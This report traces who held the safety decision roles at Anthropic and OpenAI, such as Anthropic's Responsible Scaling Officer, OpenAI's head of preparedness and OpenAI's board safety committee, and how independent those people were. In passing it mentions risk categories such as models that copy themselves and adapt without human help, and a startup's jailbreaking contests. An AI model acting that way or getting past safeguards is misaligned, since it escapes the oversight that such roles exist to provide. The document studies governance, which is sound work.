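# Who Has Held the Safety Decision Roles at Frontier AI Developers, 2023 to 2026

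## What a designated safety decision role is

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Since 2023 these companies have published policies on how they judge whether a new model is safe enough to train, use or release, and they have given particular officers, team heads and committees a part in that judgement. A safety decision role is any such post or committee seat. Nearly all the people in these roles are employees or directors of the company whose models they judge, so it matters who they are, what else they do there and who can remove them from the role.

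Such a policy is usually called a safety framework. It sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for, what safeguards those capabilities require, and who decides. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023.

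### Why a framework has to name someone

Most frameworks use thresholds. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has a High threshold and a Critical one. A model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, for instance, if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI commits not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too.

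Applying that rule requires human judgment. Nobody can safely test whether a novice could build a weapon, so the automated tests measure proxies, and OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Someone has to decide whether a score just under the threshold is really a pass, and how much remaining risk is small enough, since OpenAI sets no numerical limit for that risk.

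Anthropic now relies even more on judgement. Its earlier policy set ascending safety levels, each with its own required protections. Version 3, from February 2026, replaced most of that with regular Risk Reports, in which the company argues that the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect in July, gives the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) the authority to reject that argument.

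### Four kinds of role

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is the clearest example of a policy officer, a staff member who is accountable for the whole framework and signs off on decisions under it. The RSO's duties include approving relevant training and release decisions based on the risk assessments.

A policy officer relies on other people's findings when signing off. At OpenAI, the head of preparedness is responsible for those findings and leads the team that assesses catastrophic risks. The first version of OpenAI's framework assigned this team research, evaluations, monitoring and forecasting, as well as regular reports on that work. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) describes a December 2025 job listing that put the head of preparedness in charge of the framework's technical strategy and execution, and placed the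 post in the company's Safety Systems group. The head of preparedness influences decisions mostly by choosing what to test for and how hard to test.

OpenAI's reports go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of leaders from across the company. SAG reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. It also approves the descriptions of how a given harm might come about, and makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release a model.

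The board committee sits above the staff, and its members are directors. OpenAI's is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit. In an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee oversees major releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved. Under the slightly different terms of the Preparedness Framework, published two months later, the committee reviews decisions and can demand information, but the board has the power to reverse them.

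Companies combine these roles differently. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2023 version, summarises OpenAI's decision chain as a team that does the technical work, a group that recommends, leaders who decide and a board that can overrule them, with no separate policy officer. Anthropic describes no standing advisory group. Its experts draft the Risk Report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the RSO approve it and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that rival models pose much the same danger anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report themselves.

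OpenAI's arrangement may change. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, announced that the company would revise the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes a rewrite already under way.

### One model, from test results to release

Suppose a company has all four roles and wants to release its model, Heron, on 1 June. It follows OpenAI's written procedure, with a policy officer added.

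In April Heron scores above the line on the automated biology tests, and the head of the evidence team has to write this up in a capabilities report. The head cannot forbid the release but can delay it by saying that the tests are not finished, because a company that follows its own framework cannot take the next step without the report. Accepting a weak test that puts Heron below the line would be a worse error than delaying the release needlessly, because everyone later in the process would be reading a report that is more reassuring than the evidence justifies.

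The advisory group gets the report in early May. It can find that Heron has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper study, such as trials with human experts. If it finds that Heron has crossed, the company writes a safeguards report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the protection against each, how well those protections worked in testing, and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose other terms. In this example, it finds the safeguards inadequate because a patient attacker can get past the filters, and it proposes releasing Heron only to vetted laboratories.

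The group's recommendation is still advice. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leaders can reject it or decide without waiting for the group, which cannot "filibuster", in the framework's word. The group can therefore stop Heron only while the leaders accept its advice.

The policy officer comes next and can refuse to sign. If the signature is required, this is the only point at which a single employee's refusal blocks the model's release. How much power the officer has in practice depends on the details of the policy. Anthropic's policy requires approval from both the chief executive and the RSO, but its sections on procedure and governance contain no rule for what happens when the two disagree.

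Suppose the officer signs, and the company plans a general release after all. In the last week of May, its leaders brief the board committee. The committee can delay Heron, and the full board can overturn the decision. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* welcomes an explicit override like this, because without one directors might have no option short of firing the chief executive. On paper, it is the strongest power in the chain, but it comes last, when a launch date is already set and the directors know mainly what the leaders have told them. OpenAI's 2023 plan partly addressed this by having the advisory group send its reports to the leaders and the board at the same time. The 2025 version leaves out that requirement and gives the committee "visibility into processes" and the right to ask for reports.

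Real cases are harder to follow from outside. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The framework's guideline for that threshold is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first for any model, and judged the safeguards good enough for release.

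Somebody had to decide whether "halt" applied from the early warning or only from the firm finding, and whether it allowed small training runs. Somebody also had to decide that the new safeguards were enough. OpenAI describes the tests and delays in detail but uses "we" throughout, so readers cannot tell whether the advisory group, the chief executive or the board committee held Astra back, or who allowed it to proceed.

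### What bears on independence

A person in one of these roles is independent to the extent that they could fail a model without being penalized for it. Companies often make claims about this. In 2024, for example, OpenAI announced that the SSC would become an "independent Board oversight committee". A role's stated independence is what the company's documents or spokespeople say about its freedom from the people whose work it judges. An outsider can compare that claim with plainer facts about the person who holds the role.

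One such fact is whether the holder has a concurrent post, meaning any other research, product, executive or outside job held at the same time. Suppose Heron's company makes its chief of research the policy officer as well. The chief's staff spent nine months building Heron. The chief hired them, argued for the computing power and agreed to the June date. Refusing to sign would mean telling the staff that their work must wait and telling the chief executive that the plan was wrong. This matters even if the chief is honest, because when a result is borderline, every other part of the job gives the chief reasons to choose the reading that allows signing.

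There is a case for the arrangement, though. The research chief probably understands Heron better than anyone else who could make the safety decision, and can order engineers to fix the filters. Anthropic makes its RSO responsible for seeing that the policy has enough resources, which might be difficult for an officer with no standing in the company. Some concurrent posts probably help too. The SSC's chair in 2024, Zico Kolter, ran the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. A professor with a salary from elsewhere has less to lose by annoying OpenAI, though presumably also less time to read its reports.

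The reporting line is the chain of managers above the holder, who set the holder's pay, workload and prospects. Anthropic regards such chains as a possible source of bias, since it has written rules about them. Staff who want to report a breach of the policy must be able to take it to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO, and a complaint about the RSO must reach a member of the board. The rules for outside reviewers of Risk Reports are stricter. Neither the reviewers nor anyone above them in their own organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone who works there. Anthropic does not apply this test to the RSO, and an employee who owns shares in the company would fail it.

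Length of service is harder to interpret. Members of OpenAI's advisory group serve for one year, and the company's leaders may reappoint them, so a member who wants another year has some reason to avoid conflict with those leaders. But someone six weeks into the job has to rely on the team to explain the last model's results, and if the post changes hands often, there may never be a holder who has served long enough to tell that standards have slipped.

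OpenAI's leaders appoint the advisory group's members and chair, and accept or reject its recommendations. The framework does not protect members from being replaced mid-term. A chief executive normally cannot dismiss a director this way, which is much of the reason for having a board committee. OpenAI's directors also have a different duty. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, stresses that on safety and security questions they may consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The same critics write that the SSC "supposedly" has an effective right of approval over releases, so they are evidently unsure how much this power matters in practice.

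A company can remove someone from a safety decision role without dismissing them. A reassignment moves the holder, or the role's duties, to another post or team in the same company. If the head of Heron's evidence team transfers to a product group in mid-May, a deputy can finish the report on time. Nobody has been sacked and the framework is unchanged, but the person who had doubts about the biology test no longer works on it. Duties can also move while the people stay, for instance when a company divides a team's work among several others. Outsiders may then struggle to tell whether a reassignment has happened at all. The Financial Times wrote that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

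These facts affect how far an outsider should rely on a particular judgement, though none of them proves that it was wrong. Outsiders have to rely heavily on such judgements because outside checks are limited. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact, which they compare to a pupil grading their own homework. They suggest, among other remedies, that the board approve any model above a certain level of capability before the company deploys it.

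### Safety researchers who decide nothing

Many people with "safety" in their job title have no say over a release. The head of an alignment team, which works on making models behave as their developers intend, may run a large group, publish well-known papers and speak for the company in public without having any formal part in the decision. OpenAI's 2023 framework, for example, gives an advisory role to Superalignment, then the company's research team for controlling AI much smarter than people. It lists Superalignment among the teams that Preparedness would consult about safeguards.

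A research leader therefore belongs in a record of safety decision roles only if the company's documents give them a part in approving, delaying or overseeing a model on safety grounds. Some cases are close. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework gives the leader of the company's safety organisation oversight of the framework, in partnership with the advisory group, which is enough to count. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, lets the head of Safety Systems and the head of preparedness propose changes to that document. That right alone would be weak grounds for inclusion, because the general counsel has it too.

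Both documents describe posts without naming the people who hold them. Names and start dates have to come from company announcements, job listings and the press.

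## 2023: the first appointments at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI created their first safety decision roles about five weeks apart in the autumn of 2023. Both had agreed to voluntary safety commitments that July, and the British government was about to host its AI Safety Summit. OpenAI immediately named the person in charge, while Anthropic described a post without saying who held it.

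### Anthropic's officer

Anthropic's (2023) first Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September, requires a "designated member of staff" to make sure that the company carries out its commitments properly. This requirement is the seventh of the policy's eight procedural commitments. Every quarter, the officer reports to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust on implementation and lists any deficiencies. The officer must report substantial failures sooner.

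That is the full job description, and it gives the Responsible Scaling Officer nothing to sign. The first policy was meant to leave little to anyone's discretion. Anthropic would test a model every three months and after every fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training techniques as if they were extra computing power. If a test showed the model nearing the next safety level before the protections for that level were ready, Anthropic had to pause training. The policy then required an analysis of whether the test had been too cautious, but didn't assign it to anyone. In the worst case, where a model had already passed the threshold for the next level, the policy named the chief executive and the chief information security officer among those who would decide whether to delete it, but not the Responsible Scaling Officer.

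The RSO gained the power to approve a year later. Under the October 2024 version, excerpted in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the RSO together make "the ultimate determination" on whether a model is safely below a threshold. The RSO also signs off under today's policy, but in 2023 the first RSO was closer to a compliance officer with direct access to the board.

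The board had more power, since it had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the trust. This included changes to the tests. If staff decided that a test had been too cautious, they had to write new ones and get the board to approve the revised policy before training could resume. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained the reason in an interview for VentureBeat's *Anthropic's new policy takes aim at catastrophic AI risks*, saying that when the same company releases models and tests them, "there is a temptation to make the tests too easy". Board approval is a decent guard against rewriting a test after an unwelcome result, but it does much less to stop staff from running a test half-heartedly, because that requires no change to the policy.

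McCandlish was probably already the officer by then, though VentureBeat's article identifies McCandlish only as a co-founder. Anthropic (2023) announced the policy and explained the board's role but did not mention the officer. In May 2024, Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still used only the title. Anthropic does not seem to have named its first RSO on its website until 15 October 2024, almost thirteen months after creating the post. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) named McCandlish and announced that Jared Kaplan was taking over.

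According to the same announcement, McCandlish would continue as Chief Technology Officer. It states that McCandlish had been RSO "over the last year" and had overseen the policy's initial implementation, which suggests a start at or near the policy's launch, but the exact date is not public. The announcement does not make clear whether McCandlish was already CTO in September 2023, but McCandlish held both posts by the end of his time as RSO.

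McCandlish's technical duties matter here because the policy's main sanction was a pause in training. When McCandlish moved from CTO to Chief Architect in October 2025, Anthropic described the new role as "continuing to lead pretraining", the first and largest stage of building a model. It is unclear when McCandlish began leading pretraining. If it was by 2023, McCandlish was running the training and would also have had to report any failure to pause it.

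Anthropic reviewed its own compliance over the first year and found that staff had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that the rules for recording changes to provisional tests were unclear. It also found that models might have done slightly better on some tests with standard techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The company judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe. These failings are small, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them, but the possible underestimate of performance is a mild case of the easy test that McCandlish had worried about.

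Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team, which exists to criticise the company's safety work from within, also raised such doubts. According to Anthropic, the team commented on possible under-testing of the Claude 3 Opus model, and those comments went to the board. By May 2024, staff could also report breaches of the policy anonymously. Their reports went to the RSO, who was a co-founder, and the post describes no other route for complaints.

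### OpenAI's head of preparedness

OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* announced the Preparedness team, led by Aleksander Madry, as part of the company's contribution to the British summit. The team would test models for dangerous capabilities and attack them internally to find weaknesses, in four areas: personalised persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and models that copy themselves and adapt without human help. The entry *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023) in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, dates the announcement's companion paper to 26 October.

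The team also had to write what OpenAI called a Risk-Informed Development Policy, which was to include a governance structure for holding the company to account. *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, a forum post by a colleague of Madry's, described it as "our version of an RSP". OpenAI published the policy in December as the Preparedness Framework. Madry, as head of preparedness, therefore led the drafting of the rules under which other people would judge his team's evidence, although he said that the whole company had helped to shape them.

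Madry was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). DIGIT, a technology news site, reported from LinkedIn that Madry had been full-time at OpenAI for about six months, which means he started in the spring of 2023. Madry still directed MIT's Center for Deployable Machine Learning but was on leave. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor DIGIT mentions a second post inside the company, whereas McCandlish had one. How much protection the MIT post gave Madry depends on the terms of the leave, and OpenAI's announcement does not mention MIT.

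Madry described the plans twice in public before the framework came out. In the *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum on 6 December, he said that an internal advisory body would inform safety decisions. Three days later, in the talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (2023), he said its members would come from product and research as well as from the safety teams, including Preparedness.

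An audience member objected that a group made up only of OpenAI employees would have an obvious selection bias. Madry largely agreed about the danger ("I really don't like groupthink") but said the group's role was to guide the company's internal governance, with input from outside testers and auditors. That is a fair answer to the concern about narrow thinking, but it doesn't address the incentives of a product manager who has to advise on delaying a product.

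### The chain in the first Preparedness Framework

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dated 18 December, OpenAI graded each kind of risk from a model as low, medium, high or critical, both with and without safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if every risk was medium or below with safeguards, and could develop it further only if every risk was high or below with safeguards. The decision chain was responsible for determining a model's grade and how to respond to it.

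The process started with OpenAI's Preparedness team, which recorded the risk grades on a Scorecard. The team also did testing and forecasting, and looked for dangers that nobody had yet listed. Every month it sent the same report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the company's leaders and the board. The SAG chair, the leaders or the board could change how often the reports came.

SAG then weighed the evidence, but its chair made "any final decisions needed for the SAG". The chair sent each case to the company's leaders with a draft of the next steps and the reasons for them, and copied in the board and the Preparedness team. In an emergency, the team could ask for a fast track. OpenAI wanted SAG's proposals to be as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible without compromising safety, and it regarded a pause as a last resort. These preferences slightly biased SAG's advice toward milder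 measures from the outset.

As under the later framework, the leaders who received SAG's advice also chose its members and chair. They were to consult the board on these appointments, "as is common for important roles in general", but did not need its consent. Both the members and the chair were supposed to rotate. The framework does not name the chair or members. In a later change relevant to Madry's account of the membership, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes SAG as a group of internal safety leaders and does not mention product staff.

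The chief executive or a person they designated then made every kind of decision under the framework, including changes to the Scorecard and to the framework itself.

The board came last and could review or reverse a decision, demand information, or order a different course. It was also to receive the relevant documents automatically. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* interprets these provisions in light of "recent events". In the month before the framework appeared, OpenAI's directors had dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and he had returned. It was uncertain whether a board would overrule a chief executive who had just survived being fired.

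OpenAI described two hypothetical cases. In the first, the monthly report raises a newly trained model to high risk for persuasion. The SAG chair accepts the evidence, which blocks release and triggers tighter security. The Preparedness team collects proposals for safeguards, SAG and the company's leaders agree to them, and the board does not overrule the decision. Further tests return the model to medium risk, an outside audit confirms the result, and the release goes ahead. The second case is a forecast of critical risk in cybersecurity, and again everyone agrees at every step. The examples show how a decision moves through the company, but they don't cover the situation the chain exists for, in which the Preparedness team rates a risk high and the chief executive rates it medium.

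### One officer against a chain

The clearest difference between the two designs was that OpenAI's chief executive made decisions that stood unless the board reversed them, while Anthropic was bound by its written rule until the board changed it. Anthropic's directors also had to approve a looser policy before it took effect, whereas OpenAI's had to step in to stop one. Anthropic's 2023 design was stricter on this point, even though its officer had no veto.

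Anthropic gave one officer the job of noticing when the company broke its written rules. The board and the trust were to receive test results promptly, which gave them some means of checking. For everything else, such as whether staff had tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities, they depended heavily on the officer's list of deficiencies. OpenAI spread the work across a team and an advisory group, so more people would see a doubtful result and could question it, though most of them owed their place in the process to the chief executive.

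Neither company claimed much independence for these insiders. OpenAI described the third parties who would audit its evaluations as independent. They would do so at intervals set by SAG or when the leaders or the board asked. Even this plan was tentative, because both of OpenAI's worked examples include an audit only if the company can find "qualified and effective auditors". OpenAI also planned safety drills at least once a year, partly to test how its default responses held up against "the pressures of our business or our culture". Anthropic relied on its board and the trust, and wrote in May 2024 that it intended to add "more independent checks over time".

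Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework restricts what other jobs the RSO or the head of preparedness may hold, or protects either from removal. Neither requires the company to tell the public who holds the post or when it changes hands. Anthropic could therefore give the RSO's duties to its CTO, and later to its chief science officer, and OpenAI could move Madry to other work in 2024, without either company violating its own rules.

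## 2024: OpenAI reassigns its head of preparedness and creates a board safety committee

At the start of 2024, Aleksander Madry was the only person below the chief executive whom OpenAI had publicly named to a safety decision role. The Preparedness Framework did not name the members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and the board had no safety committee. By the end of the year, Madry was working on AI reasoning, other people were running the preparedness team, and a board safety committee of four directors had the authority to delay a release. OpenAI announced the committee on its website, but a reporter revealed Madry's move.

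### May: a committee that includes the chief executive

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May, and the company disbanded the team. Superalignment had only an advisory role in the Preparedness Framework, so disbanding it removed nobody from the decision chain, but the episode brought OpenAI bad publicity. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to TIME, OpenAI also faced criticism that month for exit agreements under which departing staff could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI later promised to remove those terms.

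On 28 May the board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to make recommendations to the full board on "critical safety and security decisions" (OpenAI, 2024). Its first task was to evaluate and further develop the company's processes and safeguards over 90 days. OpenAI had just begun training its next frontier model.

Bret Taylor chaired the committee and led it with three other directors, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and chief executive Sam Altman. The other five members were employees: Madry, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the heads of three other teams, Lilian Weng (Safety Systems), Matt Knight (security) and John Schulman (alignment science). Counting Altman, six of the nine members worked for the company. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the board and the committee in June, bringing the committee to ten members. OpenAI also planned to consult outside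 experts, including the former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin, though Joyce already advised the company on security.

Altman's seat was awkward because he already had the final say on releases, unless the board overruled him. As a committee member, he would also help advise the board on those decisions, alongside five people who worked for him. This was defensible for a 90-day review of procedures, since the staff members knew how the tests worked and the committee could only make recommendations, but it would have been a weak permanent check on releases.

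*OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees by dismantling the old one* (Morris, 2024) reported that Altman would lead a new team "with the same charge" as the one he had dismantled. This slightly overstates the case, because Taylor chaired the committee and the dismantled team, Superalignment, had been a research team. *Sam Altman Leaves OpenAI's Safety Committee but Accountability Still Questioned* (Tech.co, 2024) reported that US senators and former employees criticised Altman's place on the committee, and that some of the former employees thought it undermined the committee's power.

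In an open letter in June, a group of current and former OpenAI employees made the broader complaint that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not be enough to change this. If they were right, taking Altman off the committee would have only a limited effect.

### July: Madry moves to AI reasoning

About seven weeks into the review, OpenAI removed Madry as head of preparedness, a role he had publicly held for less than nine months. It told staff in the week of 15 July, but the exact day is not public. The Information was the first to report the change, on 23 July, in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*.

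OpenAI's leaders told employees that Madry would have a "bigger role within the research organization", doing fundamental work on reasoning, a model's ability to work through a problem in steps. One person who saw the announcement told The Information that the new job looked far less prominent than the old one. On the day the story came out, Altman wrote on X that Madry was working on a new and very important research project, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports* (2024). OpenAI told CNBC that he would still do core safety work.

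These descriptions of the new job don't explain why Madry had to give up the old one, or why OpenAI made the change halfway through a safety review he sat on. The company may simply have wanted a strong researcher on a project it cared about. Reasoning was plainly a priority, since OpenAI released its o1 series of reasoning models that September. Madry was still on leave from MIT, where he also co-led the AI Policy Forum, so he could have returned there. His decision to take the new job instead is weak evidence that he did not see it as a punishment.

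A former senior OpenAI employee told Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, that Madry's reassignment was particularly alarming because he had at one point been the only person in a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all". Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, said that summer that people focused on AGI safety and preparedness were "being increasingly marginalized" at the company. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for the systems it hopes to build that would surpass people at most tasks.) Neither comment shows what the company intended.

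CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry to role focused on AI reasoning* noted that the decision came less than a week before a group of senators wrote to Altman about safety. In their letter, sent on 22 July, the senators asked how OpenAI was meeting its public safety commitments and how it evaluated its own progress, with answers due by 13 August. The letter can hardly have caused the earlier reassignment, unless OpenAI knew it was coming, and CNBC reported no link beyond the dates.

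The reassignment moved Madry from assessing OpenAI's models to helping build them. He had led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, and he left the preparedness team seven months after OpenAI published it. OpenAI did not need outside consent to reassign him and did not announce the change before the press reported it. Its web page on the SSC, updated in June to add Nakasone, still listed Madry as head of preparedness, and Tech.co was still using that title for him in September.

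### Candela, Weng and Patwardhan

In his post on X, Altman named Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng as Madry's successors. Reuters reported that they were taking over the preparedness team "in the meanwhile", which sounds temporary. Madry did not return to the role, and Candela held it until the spring of 2025.

A third person, OpenAI researcher Tejal Patwardhan, may have done much of the daily management. The Information reported that Patwardhan would manage much of the team's work, according to an earlier version of the Reuters article. Obsolete, also citing The Information, describes this as running day-to-day operations. Altman's post, as Reuters reported it, did not mention Patwardhan.

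A short biography of Candela on OpenAI's 2025 event page *Careers at the Frontier* lists earlier jobs as a technical fellow at LinkedIn and as the technical lead for responsible AI at Facebook, where Candela had also built up the applied machine learning group. It lists one outside post, on the technical advisory board of Inditex, the Spanish clothing company that owns Zara. OpenAI does not date that appointment, so it is unclear whether Candela held it in 2024.

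Stackforce's *Joaquin Quiñonero Candela*, a recruitment site's copy of Candela's career profile, lists chairing the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) among the duties of the head of preparedness. The 2023 framework had described these jobs separately. If Candela held both posts at once, he ran the tests and also had the final say within SAG on what the results meant.

This is uncertain because the profile is Candela's own summary of the job, and it dates the preparedness post from March 2024, although OpenAI was still calling Madry the head of preparedness in late May. Candela probably joined the company in March, since the job at LinkedIn ended that month. The profile doesn't give separate dates for the SAG chair. Sandhini Agarwal was leading the group by about February 2025, so any overlap probably lasted no more than about seven months.

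The overlap had a practical advantage, because a chair who knows the tests well is harder to mislead about them. Neither post involved building or selling a product, so Candela also had less reason to want a model to pass than a research chief would have had. But OpenAI lost a second opinion, because a head of preparedness who has settled for a weak test is unlikely to object to it later as chair of SAG.

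From July to September, Weng continued to run Safety Systems while sharing responsibility for preparedness with Candela and sitting on the SSC, which was reviewing the work of both groups. How Weng and Candela divided preparedness is not public. Only Candela appears as a former head of preparedness in OpenAI's later material, so Weng may have supervised the team rather than run it. This is a guess, but it would fit the December 2025 job listing, which put the post inside Safety Systems.

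Weng left OpenAI in November 2024 and later joined the startup Thinking Machines Lab. Johannes Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst, became head of Safety Systems, WIRED reported. Whether Heidecke also took on Weng's share of the preparedness work is not public.

The changes were hard to follow even inside OpenAI. One former employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was never really clear what the company had promised or who was working on it.

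### September: four directors and a power to delay

Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board and the SSC in August, the same month Schulman left for Anthropic. By the end of the 90 days, two of the five staff members no longer held the jobs OpenAI had listed for them.

OpenAI adopted the committee's recommendations and published them on 16 September in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The first was independent governance, under which the SSC would become a board oversight committee chaired by Kolter, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Altman, Taylor and the staff members left the committee.

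The committee's powers grew at the same time. Company leaders would brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases, and it would receive regular reports on current and future models, including how they behaved after release. It would also have regular contact with OpenAI's safety and security teams, which would make it easier to find out about anything the chief executive's circle had left out.

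The committee was also to approve a new "integrated safety and security framework" with defined success criteria for launches. Until then, the chief executive could change such rules unless the board stepped in. If the committee did approve the criteria, it could influence every later launch decision without having to block a launch.

News coverage focused on the authority to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI said the SSC would oversee launches "along with the full board", and that this oversight included the authority to delay. The wording leaves unclear whether the SSC's four directors could hold up a model by themselves or would need the rest of the board, on which Altman still sat. OpenAI's later statement for the Paris AI summit supports the first reading, since it gives the power to the committee.

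OpenAI cited the SSC's review of o1 as an early example of the committee's work. The review covered the criteria OpenAI used to judge whether o1 was fit to launch and the results of the model's safety evaluations. But OpenAI had already released o1 when it announced that the SSC "will become" independent, so the old committee, with Altman still a member, presumably did the review, though OpenAI did not specify which members took part. The review is therefore poor evidence of how the new committee would behave.

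OpenAI never really explained Altman's exit from the committee. Its announcement did not mention him, and only the list of members showed that he had gone. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, wrote that the change seemed meant to address concerns about conflicts of interest, which is the natural interpretation given the criticism since May. An OpenAI spokesperson declined to comment when Obsolete asked about the change the following spring.

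### The members' other posts

OpenAI's announcement listed one current or former job for each member. Three other accounts list some of the members' other jobs: Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon's Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee*, Verdict's *OpenAI forms safety committee as it begins training new AI model* and ETCentric's *OpenAI Bestows Independent Oversight on Safety Committee*.

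| Member | Joined the board | Main job, current or former | Other posts reported in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | August 2024 | Head of the Machine Learning Department, Carnegie Mellon University | Chief expert at Bosch; chief technical adviser at Gray Swan |
| Adam D'Angelo | 2018 | Co-founder and chief executive of Quora | None in these accounts |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Retired US Army general | None in these accounts |
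| Nicole Seligman | March 2024 | Former executive vice president and general counsel of Sony | Director of Intuitive Machines, a space exploration company |

Kolter also has a post at Gray Swan, a startup that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses, a practice called red teaming, and sells protection against such attacks. The university called him the company's chief technical adviser, but Gray Swan's leadership page, *Research-First AI Security*, lists him as a co-founder and chief scientist. The company says there that its customers include developers of frontier models.

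Gray Swan has worked for OpenAI. In a profile for a technology conference, the company wrote that it began by red teaming for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and that this work led it to build Arena, its public platform for attacking models. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, Arena was taking entries for a "jailbreaking" championship, a contest in getting past models' safeguards, by 27 August 2024. Taken literally, the profile implies that Gray Swan had worked for at least some of those developers by that month, when Kolter joined OpenAI's board. But the profile is marketing copy and doesn't date the work for OpenAI, so it isn't enough to establish whether OpenAI was already a client when Kolter became chair.

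Gray Swan advertises the relationship on its home page, where it displays the logos of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon and Anthropic under the words "trusted by" and calls itself the leading evaluator of how well frontier models are aligned before release. It made a similar claim about its standing with the leading developers when it announced a $40 million funding round.

Kolter's position at Gray Swan could have influenced him in either direction. Gray Swan sells to OpenAI, so it has a reason not to annoy the company. But a demanding committee might create more work for red teamers, and Gray Swan's other clients compete with OpenAI and could gain from a delay. The university disclosed the position. People who know how to break AI models are also scarce, so a ban on every such tie might have left OpenAI with a less capable chair. Still, Kolter had a financial interest in the industry he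 was overseeing, and OpenAI's announcement mentioned neither Gray Swan nor any rule for when he should step aside.

Less is on record about the other members. OpenAI named D'Angelo's company, Quora, but did not say whether it bought from AI developers or sold to them. The omission matters because D'Angelo was the only one of the four whom OpenAI described as running a business. Accounts of the committee also omit this information for Bosch and Intuitive Machines. Nakasone had led US Cyber Command, but OpenAI gave no current employer for him.

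D'Angelo was also the only one of the four who was on the board when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. The other three joined after Altman's return and had not been through a serious dispute between OpenAI's directors and its chief executive, though that does not make them his allies.

### Independent of whom?

OpenAI called the new SSC independent, but critics, including Tech.co and ETCentric, pointed out that all four members were already directors of the company. ETCentric added that independent oversight generally excludes people with financial ties to a company, and that companies pay their regular board members.

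The two sides were using the word "independent" differently. Companies ordinarily count a director as independent if he or she has no management job and no other tie that would compromise judgement, and a director's fee does not usually disqualify anyone. By that standard the September committee was a large improvement. Six of the nine members in May worked for OpenAI, and none of the September members did. Altman could no longer help shape the committee's advice about his own decisions, and no member had to consider how a vote might affect his or her career at the company.

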